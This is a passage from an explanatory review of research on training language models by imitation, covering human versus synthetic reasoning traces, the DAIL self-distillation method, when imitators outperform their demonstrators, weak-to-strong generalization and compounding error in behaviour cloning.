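Most of the synthetic traces came from a more capable model than the one being trained, so the comparison may partly show the benefit of training on a stronger model's solutions. Chandra and colleagues also trained each of three models on correct solutions it had written itself. Llama-3.1-8B reached 23% on MATH with its own solutions and 19% with human ones, even though there were fewer than half as many of its own. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% with its own solutions and 17% with human ones, while Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 55% and 56%. These figures are the best scores from each run. Averaged over the whole run, Llama still scored two points higher with its own solutions, but the other two models scored about the same with either kind.

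In other studies too, the strength of a solution's author is a poor predictor of how well the trained model performs. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five base models on traces from 11 reasoning models, using the same 5,000 problems each time. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 91.1% on their mathematics tests. The small model Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.6% after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but 34.2% after training on traces from Qwen3-8B, which itself scored only 82.5%. The best traces depend on which model is being trained, since the larger Qwen3-14B learned more from DeepSeek-R1 than from Qwen3-8B.

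Training on traces from a poorly matched teacher can make a model worse. Motif Technologies' *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports the effect of adding synthetic traces to the fine-tuning data of the developers' own model. The model solved 51.8% of a set of programming problems without them, 63.7% with traces from Seed-OSS-36B, and only 33.9% with traces from OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B. The developers attribute this to GPT-OSS-120B reasoning in steps of a different size and structure, but they did not test that explanation separately. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the worst teachers for all five models in the study by Yang and colleagues.

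### Rewriting expert solutions in the model's own words

If the form of human solutions is the obstacle, it should be possible to keep an expert's mathematics and change how it is written. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents a method for this called Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL). The model that will learn from the solutions also rewrites them, so DAIL doesn't need a stronger model.

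The first problem DAIL addresses is what Mendes and colleagues call didactic shortcuts. An expert leaves out steps that a human reader can fill in, as in "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain...". In one geometry solution, the expert relies on an angle being acute without proving it. DAIL gives the problem and the expert's solution to a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, which writes out a full derivation as if it were solving the problem unaided. The learner, called the student, is the same model without access to the solution.

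This worked well for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but less well for Qwen3, which reasons at length. With the solution in front of it, Qwen3 kept referring to it and checked its own work less often. For this model, the student and the teacher therefore write each trace together in a mixed-policy rollout:

1. The student, which sees only the problem and the trace so far, proposes the next token.
2. The teacher, which also sees the expert's solution, works out the probability that it would give this token.
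3. If the probability is at or above a fixed threshold, the token stays. Otherwise the teacher picks the token.

Most of the trace can then follow the student's habits, including hesitations, while the teacher steps in when the student strays from the expert's argument.

The rewritten traces can also be flawed, because the teacher already has the expert's solution and sometimes forces the derivation to match it. For example, it might drop an irrational term because the expert's next line doesn't contain it. Mendes and colleagues call this a rationalization shortcut. A student trained by ordinary imitation would learn to copy it along with the rest of the trace.

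DAIL therefore uses a third copy of the model, the negative reference, which sees the problem and a bare list of the expert's intermediate results. With only these waypoints to go on, it tends to jump from one to the next without justification, which is the habit that the student should avoid. For each token, training minimises

KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ · KL(student ‖ negative reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the negative reference. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the push. If γ is below 1 and the student could match any probabilities exactly, the loss would be lowest when

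student ∝ (teacher / negative referenceᵞ)^(1/(1−γ))

Suppose γ is 0.5 and there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a proper justification and one that jumps to the result. The teacher gives each a probability of 50%, while the negative reference gives the justification 20% and the jump 80%. The formula gives the student probabilities of 80% for the justification and 20% for the jump. Ordinary imitation of the teacher would give each 50%.

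Mendes and colleagues tested the method on two small sets of problems. The first has 417 problems from past American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), with solutions from an online community. They kept only problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in all 32 attempts. The second has 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. Standard RLVR can't use these problems because a proof has no final answer to check.

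DAIL raised pass@128 (the probability that at least one of 128 attempts is correct) by up to 31% on harder tests. The researchers focus on this measure because the model gets only about 5% of single attempts right on the most difficult tests. Models trained on the proofs also did about as well as the untrained ones while using half as many reasoning tokens.

Direct fine-tuning on the same expert solutions made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse than before training, and so did reinforcement learning with GRPO on the 417 problems. The model succeeded in only a few lucky attempts, so there was almost nothing for GRPO to reinforce. After GRPO, the model was better at the training problems but worse at new ones. A variant that gives hints when the model is stuck did even worse.

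### How much of the obstacle is form

DAIL provides the best evidence that human solutions contain information a model can use. The same model wrote the traces and learned from them, so the gain can't come from a stronger teacher. Mendes and colleagues also gave the model only the final answer and asked it to explain how to get there. Training on those explanations made the model worse, which means the expert's intermediate steps supplied something it couldn't work out from the answer alone.

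Rewriting the expert's solutions changes more than their form. It adds steps that the expert left out, and those steps are mathematical content, even if a human reader finds them obvious. But rewriting alone wasn't enough. When Mendes and colleagues trained the model on the rewritten traces with the ordinary imitation loss, it did very well on the training problems but got worse on new ones. Part of the problem is therefore that the model is trained to copy every token equally, whoever wrote it.

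Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that have little to do with the quality of the solutions. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, for example on chemistry questions, can improve a reasoning model's answers while making it less likely to produce a valid reasoning trace. Some variants of fine-tuning improved the chemistry scores without this problem. If a model does poorly after training on human solutions, part of the reason may be that it has become less likely to reason properly before answering.

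These experiments were also limited in scale. Du and colleagues had only 50 human solutions, and the largest model in any of the comparisons with human text had 32 billion parameters. Large collections of detailed human reasoning are unlikely to appear soon, since a single expert example can cost more than $1,000, according to Mendes and colleagues. MATH had plenty of human solutions, but they were written for readers of mathematics. The results are therefore a good guide to what happens when developers train on the solutions people normally write, but only weak evidence about what people could produce with enough examples and better instructions.

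### Traces from the model itself

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no human solutions and compared training a model on its own traces with training it on those of a stronger model. The goal was to make reasoning models less wordy. The researchers had Qwen3-4B-Thinking solve 1,000 problems, then gave increasingly long portions of each trace to a sister model that answers more directly. If the sister model could solve the problem after reading only the first part, they discarded the rest. After training on these shortened traces, the model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. When trained on traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 instead, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%.

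Each of these tests has only 30 problems, so the gap on the AIME is about two problems. The model had scored 73.3% on that test before any of this training, so training on its own traces also lowered its score, though by less than training on DeepSeek-R1's did. For three other models, a set of outside traces led to average accuracy 2.7 to 6.3 percentage points higher than Fan and colleagues' method did, though with many more tokens. DeepSeek-R1 had also written those outside traces, and the three models had already learned from it, so the traces may have been familiar to them.

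In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) kept the answers from a strong model, Anthropic's Fable 5, and replaced only the reasoning. Wang trained a generator to take an answer and write Qwen-style reasoning that leads to it, imitating Alibaba's Qwen models, then trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples. The trained model scored 68.3% and 59.5% on two programming tests, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% after training on Fable 5's own reasoning for the same answers.

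The gains are less certain than they look because Wang ran each version only once. During the run with Fable 5's reasoning, the score on the first test dropped from 66% to 34% and then recovered to 65%. Wang also uses the paper to promote a service that sells such traces. Training on genuine reasoning and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model Wang could use from the student's own family, led to scores of only 47.0% and 24.6%. This may be the most useful result, because it goes against the idea that familiar text is simply better for training.

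### When familiar text teaches too little

A model learns little from a trace it could easily have written itself. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) recommends traces that are correct and "reachable", meaning the student model could plausibly have produced each step. If developers apply such a rule too strictly, they throw away the steps the model most needs to learn.

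Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the average loss of Qwen2.5-7B on different teachers' traces. The most familiar traces, from Magistral-Small, had a loss of 0.55 and led to a score of 47.6%. Traces from Qwen3-8B had a loss of 0.65 and led to the highest score, 52.0%. The least familiar, from GPT-OSS-20B, had a loss of 1.36 and led to a score of 42.7%.

One proposed measure penalises both tokens that the model gives a very high probability and tokens that it gives a very low one. It divides the sum of the token ranks in a trace by the sum of the losses, and lower is better. A token's rank is 1 if the model gives it the highest probability, 2 if it gives it the second highest, and so on. A token with a probability of 90% has rank 1 and a loss of 0.11, for a ratio of about 9.5. A token with a probability of 0.1% might have rank 200 and a loss of 6.9, for a ratio of 29.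 A token with a probability of 10% and rank 2 has a ratio of only 0.87. The best traces contain many tokens of this last kind, which have a low probability but still rank near the top. Across all teacher-student pairs, the measure had an average correlation of 0.86 with the results of training.

Selecting the likeliest text can also favour traces that repeat themselves, since a repeated sentence is easy to predict, according to *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026). But it tends to avoid traces that solve the problem and then continue with irrelevant material. Random selection, for example, picked a trace that followed a correct program with unrelated code about Android permissions. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) adds that a solution in familiar wording can still contain a wrong step, and that a valid derivation can still be hard for a particular model to learn.

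To get around this problem, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, look for familiar wording and unfamiliar problems separately. They ask each candidate teacher to rephrase some problems, measure the student's loss on the first 100 tokens, and choose the candidate with the lowest loss. They then slightly disturb the student's parameters and sort the problems by its loss on the start of the teacher's reasoning, because the undisturbed model's loss is a poor guide to difficulty. They discard the group with the lowest loss, since those problems are too easy. A model trained on 5,000 examples chosen this way, with an added step to keep the problems varied, matched the mathematics results of one trained on 89,000.

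## Whether an imitator can outperform those it imitates

Karpathy claims that a program which only imitates human players can't go beyond them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, makes the more cautious claim that imitation learning does not generally aim to produce a system better than its expert. It might still produce one by accident. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied when this happens in *Transcendence* (2024), using a few short proofs and a chess experiment. They define "transcendence" as a model trained only by imitation scoring higher than the best of its demonstrators. Their first result supports Karpathy's claim, but most of the others count against it.

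### What a perfect imitator scores

Suppose k demonstrators answer the same questions and contribute equally to the training data. Let fᵢ(y | x) be the probability that demonstrator i gives answer y to question x. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a perfect imitator's probabilities are the average of the demonstrators':

f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

A model that samples from these probabilities does as well as someone who picks a demonstrator at random for each question and repeats that person's answer. If R is the average reward, then

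R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

The average of several numbers can't be greater than the largest of them, so the model can't beat the best demonstrator. It can match the best one only if all the demonstrators are equally good. In the example of the thousand people and the hundred problems, the perfect imitator falls well short of the best person.

Karpathy's claim holds in this form. The proof assumes that the program samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, that the demonstrators all answer the same questions equally often, and that the model copies them perfectly. If any of these assumptions fails, the model may do better than its best demonstrator.

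### Always taking the most probable option

Most programs that generate text have a setting called temperature, written τ, which changes the model's probabilities before the program picks a token. The usual formula is

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options, and near zero the program takes the most probable one almost every time. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but it has the same limit.

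Suppose an expert answers questions with ten options each, knowing the answer 60% of the time and guessing at random otherwise. A tenth of the guesses are right, so the expert picks the right option with probability 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 and each wrong one with probability 0.04. A perfect imitator scores 64% at temperature 1, like the expert, but 97% at temperature 0.5 and close to 100% near zero. It is trained only to imitate the expert, on data that doesn't mark which answers were right. It outperforms the expert because the expert's mistakes are spread over nine options, while the right answers all fall on one.

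With several demonstrators, the right option can be the most common answer with a much smaller share of the answers. Suppose a test has ten options per question and covers ten subjects equally. Each of ten specialists always answers correctly in a different subject and guesses in the other nine, so each scores 19%. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess. Averaged across the specialists, the right option has a probability of 19% and each wrong option 9%. A model that has learned these averages can therefore answer every question correctly at a temperature near zero.

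Low temperature can help even when every demonstrator is usually wrong. Suppose two people each pick the right option 40% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, but each favors a different wrong option. The averages are 40% for the right option and 30% for each wrong one, so low-temperature sampling favors the right option. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the demonstrators, although the winner only needs more votes than any other option.

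In these cases the model outperforms the best demonstrator, but it is still limited to what humans can do, because an answer that nobody gives can't win the vote.

### When most people make the same mistake

The vote can also favor the wrong answer. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to a mistake that many people share and 40% to the right answer. At temperature 1 it is right 40% of the time, at 0.5 it is right 31% of the time, and near zero it is almost never right.

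A low-temperature model's score on the hundred problems therefore depends on how people go wrong. If people make different mistakes, the model could solve all 95 problems that anyone solved, including some that only a few people got right. But suppose everyone solves 30 of the problems, and on each of another 65, 46% of people are right and the other 54% all give the same wrong answer. The average person then solves about 60 problems, but the model solves only 30.

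The proofs treat an answer as a single choice, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and temperature acts on each token. People may reach the same correct result through many solutions that begin differently, so the most probable next token needn't lead to the most common answer. One way around this is to sample many complete solutions and take the most common result. In the experiment with 50 human-written competition solutions, this worked much better than single attempts.

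### Chess players without their blunders

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues collected about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". No model received the board position, the rules or the players' ratings.

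The researchers then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At that rating, the first model should average more than 90% of the points against even the best players in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players in its data.

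To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. In each position, they compared the low-temperature move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. Low temperature raised that estimate by 2.15 percentage points on average. Much of the gain came from a few positions, some of which showed increases of more than five points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

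This fits the way weak players lose. They may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one, so a model that always picks the most common move plays like a weak player without the blunders.

But the comparison with a vote is loose. After about move 16, most positions before the endgame occur only once in the data, so the model can't count how many players chose each move. It has to generalise from similar positions. Low temperature presumably also removes random errors that the model adds, such as illegal moves. That may explain part of the rise in its rating as the temperature falls, but the model still ended up far above the players it copied.

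Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They measured diversity with the normalised entropy of the moves that players chose in a given position:

H = − Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n

Here p(y) is the share of players who chose move y, and n is the number of legal moves. The entropy H is 1 if players choose every legal move equally often and 0 if they all play the same one. In positions common enough to measure, mainly openings and endgames, average entropy was highest among players rated up to 1000 and lowest among those rated up to 1500. The researchers think a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes.

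A simulation supports the general idea. Five artificial experts labelled data using distorted versions of the correct rule, and a model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The chess results are weaker evidence, because they compare only three datasets, which differ in player strength as well as diversity. They also have another possible explanation, since none of the models got much beyond a rating of 1500, which may be about as well as a model of that size can play without being shown the board.

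If the researchers are right about diversity, Karpathy's claim is closest to the truth when the demonstrators are very strong. The Go program in his example copied experts, who probably made fewer random mistakes for low temperature to remove. More of their remaining weaknesses would have been shared ones, which a vote can't correct.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading comprehension questions. They didn't compare those answers with the work of the people who wrote the training text, so this isn't a test of transcendence. They describe the chess result as "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Players rated 1500 are far below the best humans, so the chess model outperformed only its best demonstrator.

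### People who write about what they know

People writing on the web don't all answer the same questions, as that assumption requires; lawyers, for example, write more about law than cryptographers do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of random errors "skill denoising" and adds a second route to outperforming the demonstrators, "skill selection", for when they differ in what they write about.

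Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the training text on their own subject and the other wrote the rest, an imitator at temperature 1 gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the questions right in both subjects. The model outperforms both demonstrators, even without lowering the temperature, because on each question it usually copies the person who knows the subject.

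For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both in this way only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is demonstrator a's average reward on question x, g(a | x) is a's share of the text written on that question, and E is the average over the test. In other words, people have to write more about the things they do better than other people.

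The researchers tested both routes with simulated experts. They built a network of facts about invented people and places, so that no language model could have learned them in pretraining. Each expert believed some true facts and some false ones, and wrote paragraphs of sentences of the form "The {relation} of {head} is {tail}". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the true facts.

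In the skill denoising setting, every expert wrote about the whole network and made random, independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert, which is consistent with the proof.

For skill selection, the researchers divided the network into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different strengths. An expert wrote down a fact with probability

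p = αs + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy in that area and α measures how far experts keep to what they know. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose with α, but the researchers tried only values from 0.8 to 1. Even at 0.8, an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they had completely mastered as one from an area where they were always wrong. Many people on the internet show less restraint, and this experiment doesn't tell us how much of the benefit would survive them.

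A system can also try to identify the better demonstrators. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), Beliaev, Shih and colleagues trained a policy while estimating how skilled each demonstrator was in each situation, without using skill labels. The policy could then learn from each person mainly in the situations that person handled well. In tests on robot control, simple grid worlds and chess, the method beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings and could outperform even the best demonstrator.

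If the training data also includes a score for each attempt, a user can prompt the model for a higher score than any in the data. According to Zhang and colleagues, Decision Transformer, which learns from such data, can then surpass the best attempt it was trained on. But the scores are a form of reward, so this is no longer pure imitation.

Skill selection, like denoising, lets an imitator outperform its best demonstrator. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, a breadth that no individual expert is likely to match. But some person could have answered each question, so the imitator still can't solve the last five of the hundred problems.

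### Combining facts that no one person knows

Abreu and colleagues call their third route "skill generalization". One expert might know which town an inventor was born in, and another might know who founded that town. Neither could name the founder of the inventor's birthplace alone, but a model trained on both experts' writing could combine the two facts.

The researchers tested this with Llama 3.2, a newer model with about a billion parameters. They trained it on paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both halves. Then they asked two-step questions whose halves belonged to different areas of expertise. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple strategy of guessing common answers of the right type. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score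 to 37%.

When the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, it got over 60% right, probably for the same reason that written working helps with the problem about Emily's fruit. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the fact down turns skill generalization into skill selection, because each step is then something one of the experts knew.

Since none of the simulated experts could have answered these questions, the model went beyond all its demonstrators. Whether it beats the highest cap depends on what counts as something a human can do. A person who read both experts' paragraphs could easily combine them. The internet contains more text than anyone can read, though, and if one of the last five problems is unsolved only because nobody knows both facts it requires, a model might solve it this way. But looking up two facts is the simplest case, and the model still got many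 questions wrong. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", presumably meaning abilities that no demonstrator has even in part.

### Strong students of weak teachers

The remaining assumption in the proof is that the model copies its demonstrators perfectly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that a model can benefit from copying them badly. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for the people, they used small models to teach large ones:

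1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with good supervision.

They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

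If the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 75% after learning from it, and the copy trained on correct answers scores 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

The student beat its teacher in almost every test, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest teachers. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, as the reward model does in RLHF, the PGR was usually only about 10%.

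Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak labels mainly show a large student model what the task is, and that it can then apply abilities it learned in pretraining. But the labels also contain the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited data, the student would learn to reproduce them, and its PGR would fall to zero. The researchers saw signs of this even with limited data. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training examples once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak required the correct answers.

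Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues reduced this copying further by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term didn't always help, and it sometimes hurt performance when teacher and student were similar in size. For chess puzzles, it worked better to have the small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught the next.

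Later theory gives a similar picture. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) contains a proof that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The paper also warns against training for too long. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a simplified model with a single correct setting of the parameters. If the student starts close enough to that setting, at a distance d from it, the pull of training towards it is at least

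μd² − φd

The number μ measures how strongly the task pulls the student towards the correct setting, and φ limits how far the teacher's errors can push it away. The expression is positive as long as d is greater than φ/μ, so the student keeps improving until it comes within about that distance. After that, the teacher's errors may cancel any further progress. In this model, a student that starts from random parameters is too far away to benefit, and it learns almost nothing even from correct labels.

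Yao and colleagues then tested Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models, using hundreds of versions saved at different points in pretraining. Only the later versions outperformed their weak teachers, and the change was abrupt enough that the researchers called it a phase transition.

These results beat the cap set by the best demonstrator only if the demonstrators are the small models that labeled the fine-tuning data. In pretraining, the large models had also learned from text by people who were far better at these tasks than the small models. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and warn that it may make their results too optimistic about superhuman models, since pretraining text contains few examples of superhuman performance. They also worry that a large model may find human mistakes much easier to copy than a small model's, because it has read a great deal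 of human writing but may have no ready-made representation of how a small model goes wrong. The results mean that annotators' mistakes needn't limit a model trained on their solutions if it learned to do better in pretraining, but they don't show that a model can outperform everyone who wrote the text it learned from.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In all these routes, the model gets its knowledge from people who had at least part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that the imitation loss itself does not limit a model to human ability. His post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, starts from the fact that a writer may know things that a reader partway through the text has to work out.

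One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could easily choose two primes and multiply them. A model that processes the list from left to right is given the product first and has to predict the factors, which is extremely hard if the numbers are large. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but the model has to predict the outcome from the text before it. In cases like these, the author didn't need to be able to predict what the text records.

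A model that could factor the numbers in its training text would have a lower imitation loss, so training favours that ability even if no human has it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same point against the idea that a model can't be smarter than the smartest person who wrote its training text.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Several commenters agreed that predicting text keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but objected to his argument. One argued that people also constantly predict things, such as what they are about to see, and that nobody could do this perfectly either. Since both tasks are unlimited in difficulty, the commenter reasoned, comparing them is little help in judging who will be more capable. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not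 enough to solve the model's task. Another commenter thought the post's title went beyond this modest claim, because it describes the models themselves, and preferred an earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which makes only the modest claim.

A more serious objection, also from the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, is that rewarding an ability doesn't ensure that a model will acquire it. There may be no way to factor large numbers within the fixed number of operations that a model can perform before each token, in which case it would learn to guess plausible digits instead. Such tokens are also rare, so improving the prediction of ordinary sentences reduces the training loss much more. The original argument removes a reason for thinking that imitation must stop at the human level, but it doesn't estimate how far a real model will get. It implies that a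 model could in principle exceed even the highest of the three caps, but unlike the chess experiment, it doesn't provide a model that has done so.

By 2024, one reviewer of the post considered the question academic, because developers were no longer training models only on human text. The question still matters for Karpathy's argument, which depends on what imitation alone can achieve.

Even a model that predicted text better than any human wouldn't automatically write better than one because, as another commenter pointed out, text that no human would write is a prediction error. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actor who knows a character well enough to guess the character's mistakes and make them on stage. The actor may be cleverer than the character, but the performance doesn't show it. Whether a model's extra ability shows therefore depends on the prompt. The model should predict correct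 factors if the prompt looks like a list of products and their factors, but it should predict a weak student's mistakes if the prompt looks like that student's homework.

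## Errors that come from copying a demonstrator

An imitator can also do worse than its demonstrator. Small mistakes can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, and it can copy a person's confidence without the knowledge behind it.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Behaviour cloning can lead to what researchers call compounding error, where one mistake makes another more likely. During training, the model always continues from the demonstrator's earlier steps, but when it works alone, it has to continue from its own. Suppose it is solving the problem about Emily's fruit and writes that the two oranges cost $5 instead of $4. Every demonstration continues from $4, so the model has no example of what to do next.

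If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, its chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The number of wrong steps also depends on whether the model recovers after a mistake. Suppose the error rate is only 0.1%, but the model never recovers, so every step after the first mistake is wrong too. It then gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a task of 100 steps and about 19, nearly four times as many, in a task of 200.

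Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state this as a general bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved shortly before:

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

T is the number of steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert visits. T is squared because the learner can make a mistake at any step, and one mistake can spoil all the steps after it. In some tasks the damage does grow this fast.

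Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task itself.
3. The expert labels every situation the learner got into with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

The learner now practises in the situations that its own mistakes create. Apart from a constant that does not grow with T, the bound becomes

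learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the damage grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin everything, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. Extra laps of demonstrations didn't improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were all much alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The player trained by behaviour cloning often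 got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

The effect was much milder in a handwriting test, where a program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. The program read 83.6% of the letters correctly when trained with behaviour cloning and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess did little harm because the program still had the image of the next letter. A language model partway through a calculation has no such independent evidence if its next step depends on a wrong number.

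### Why long tasks need not be a problem

The 37% calculation assumes that the error rate stays at 1% however long the task is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this can be too pessimistic. Older analyses mostly counted wrong steps, whereas they studied the imitation loss. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

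expert's reward − learner's reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest total reward for one attempt, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. With a million possible policies and a single reward of 1 for success, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the expert's. The guarantee is the same for ten steps or ten thousand, as long as the set of policies stays the same.

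This is because longer demonstrations contain more evidence. A policy that errs at random on 1% of steps will differ from the expert at least once in 63% of 100-step demonstrations. Its chance of matching ten demonstrations perfectly is less than 1 in 20,000, so training would almost certainly reject it in favour of a better one. The learner and the expert also pass through the same situations until the first step on which they disagree, so the demonstrations show how often a disagreement will occur. Letting the learner act on its own therefore doesn't add a penalty that the demonstrations leave hidden.

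The result holds only if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the length of the task, so the bound grows too, but only in proportion to that length. If the expert acts partly at random, the guarantee is weaker, and halving the gap can take four times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better for every set of policies.

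The most important condition is that the expert is realisable, which means that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by having neural networks copy other networks of the same design. The gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the task when the learner had to make a simulated figure walk or play an Atari game, but it did when the learner had to close a series of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which had to be more complex for longer series.

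A human expert may not be realisable for a language model. People can look at a diagram that the model doesn't receive, work on scrap paper that they leave out of the solution, or make an inference too large for the model's layers to compute in one step. Even the best setting of the parameters then gets some steps wrong, however many demonstrations the model is trained on. Foster and colleagues show that, if this error is measured step by step, the penalty for long tasks can return. A model that can't get its error rate below 1% per step again has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

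### A teacher who makes mistakes

In practice, methods that use the learner's own attempts often beat SFT even when the expert should be realisable. In one such method, on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt, a teacher model gives its next-token probabilities at each point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is much like DAgger with a model as the expert, and it works well even when teacher and student have the same design.

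In June 2026, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offered an explanation, which is that the expert makes random mistakes:

noisy expert = (1 − η) · clean expert + η · noise

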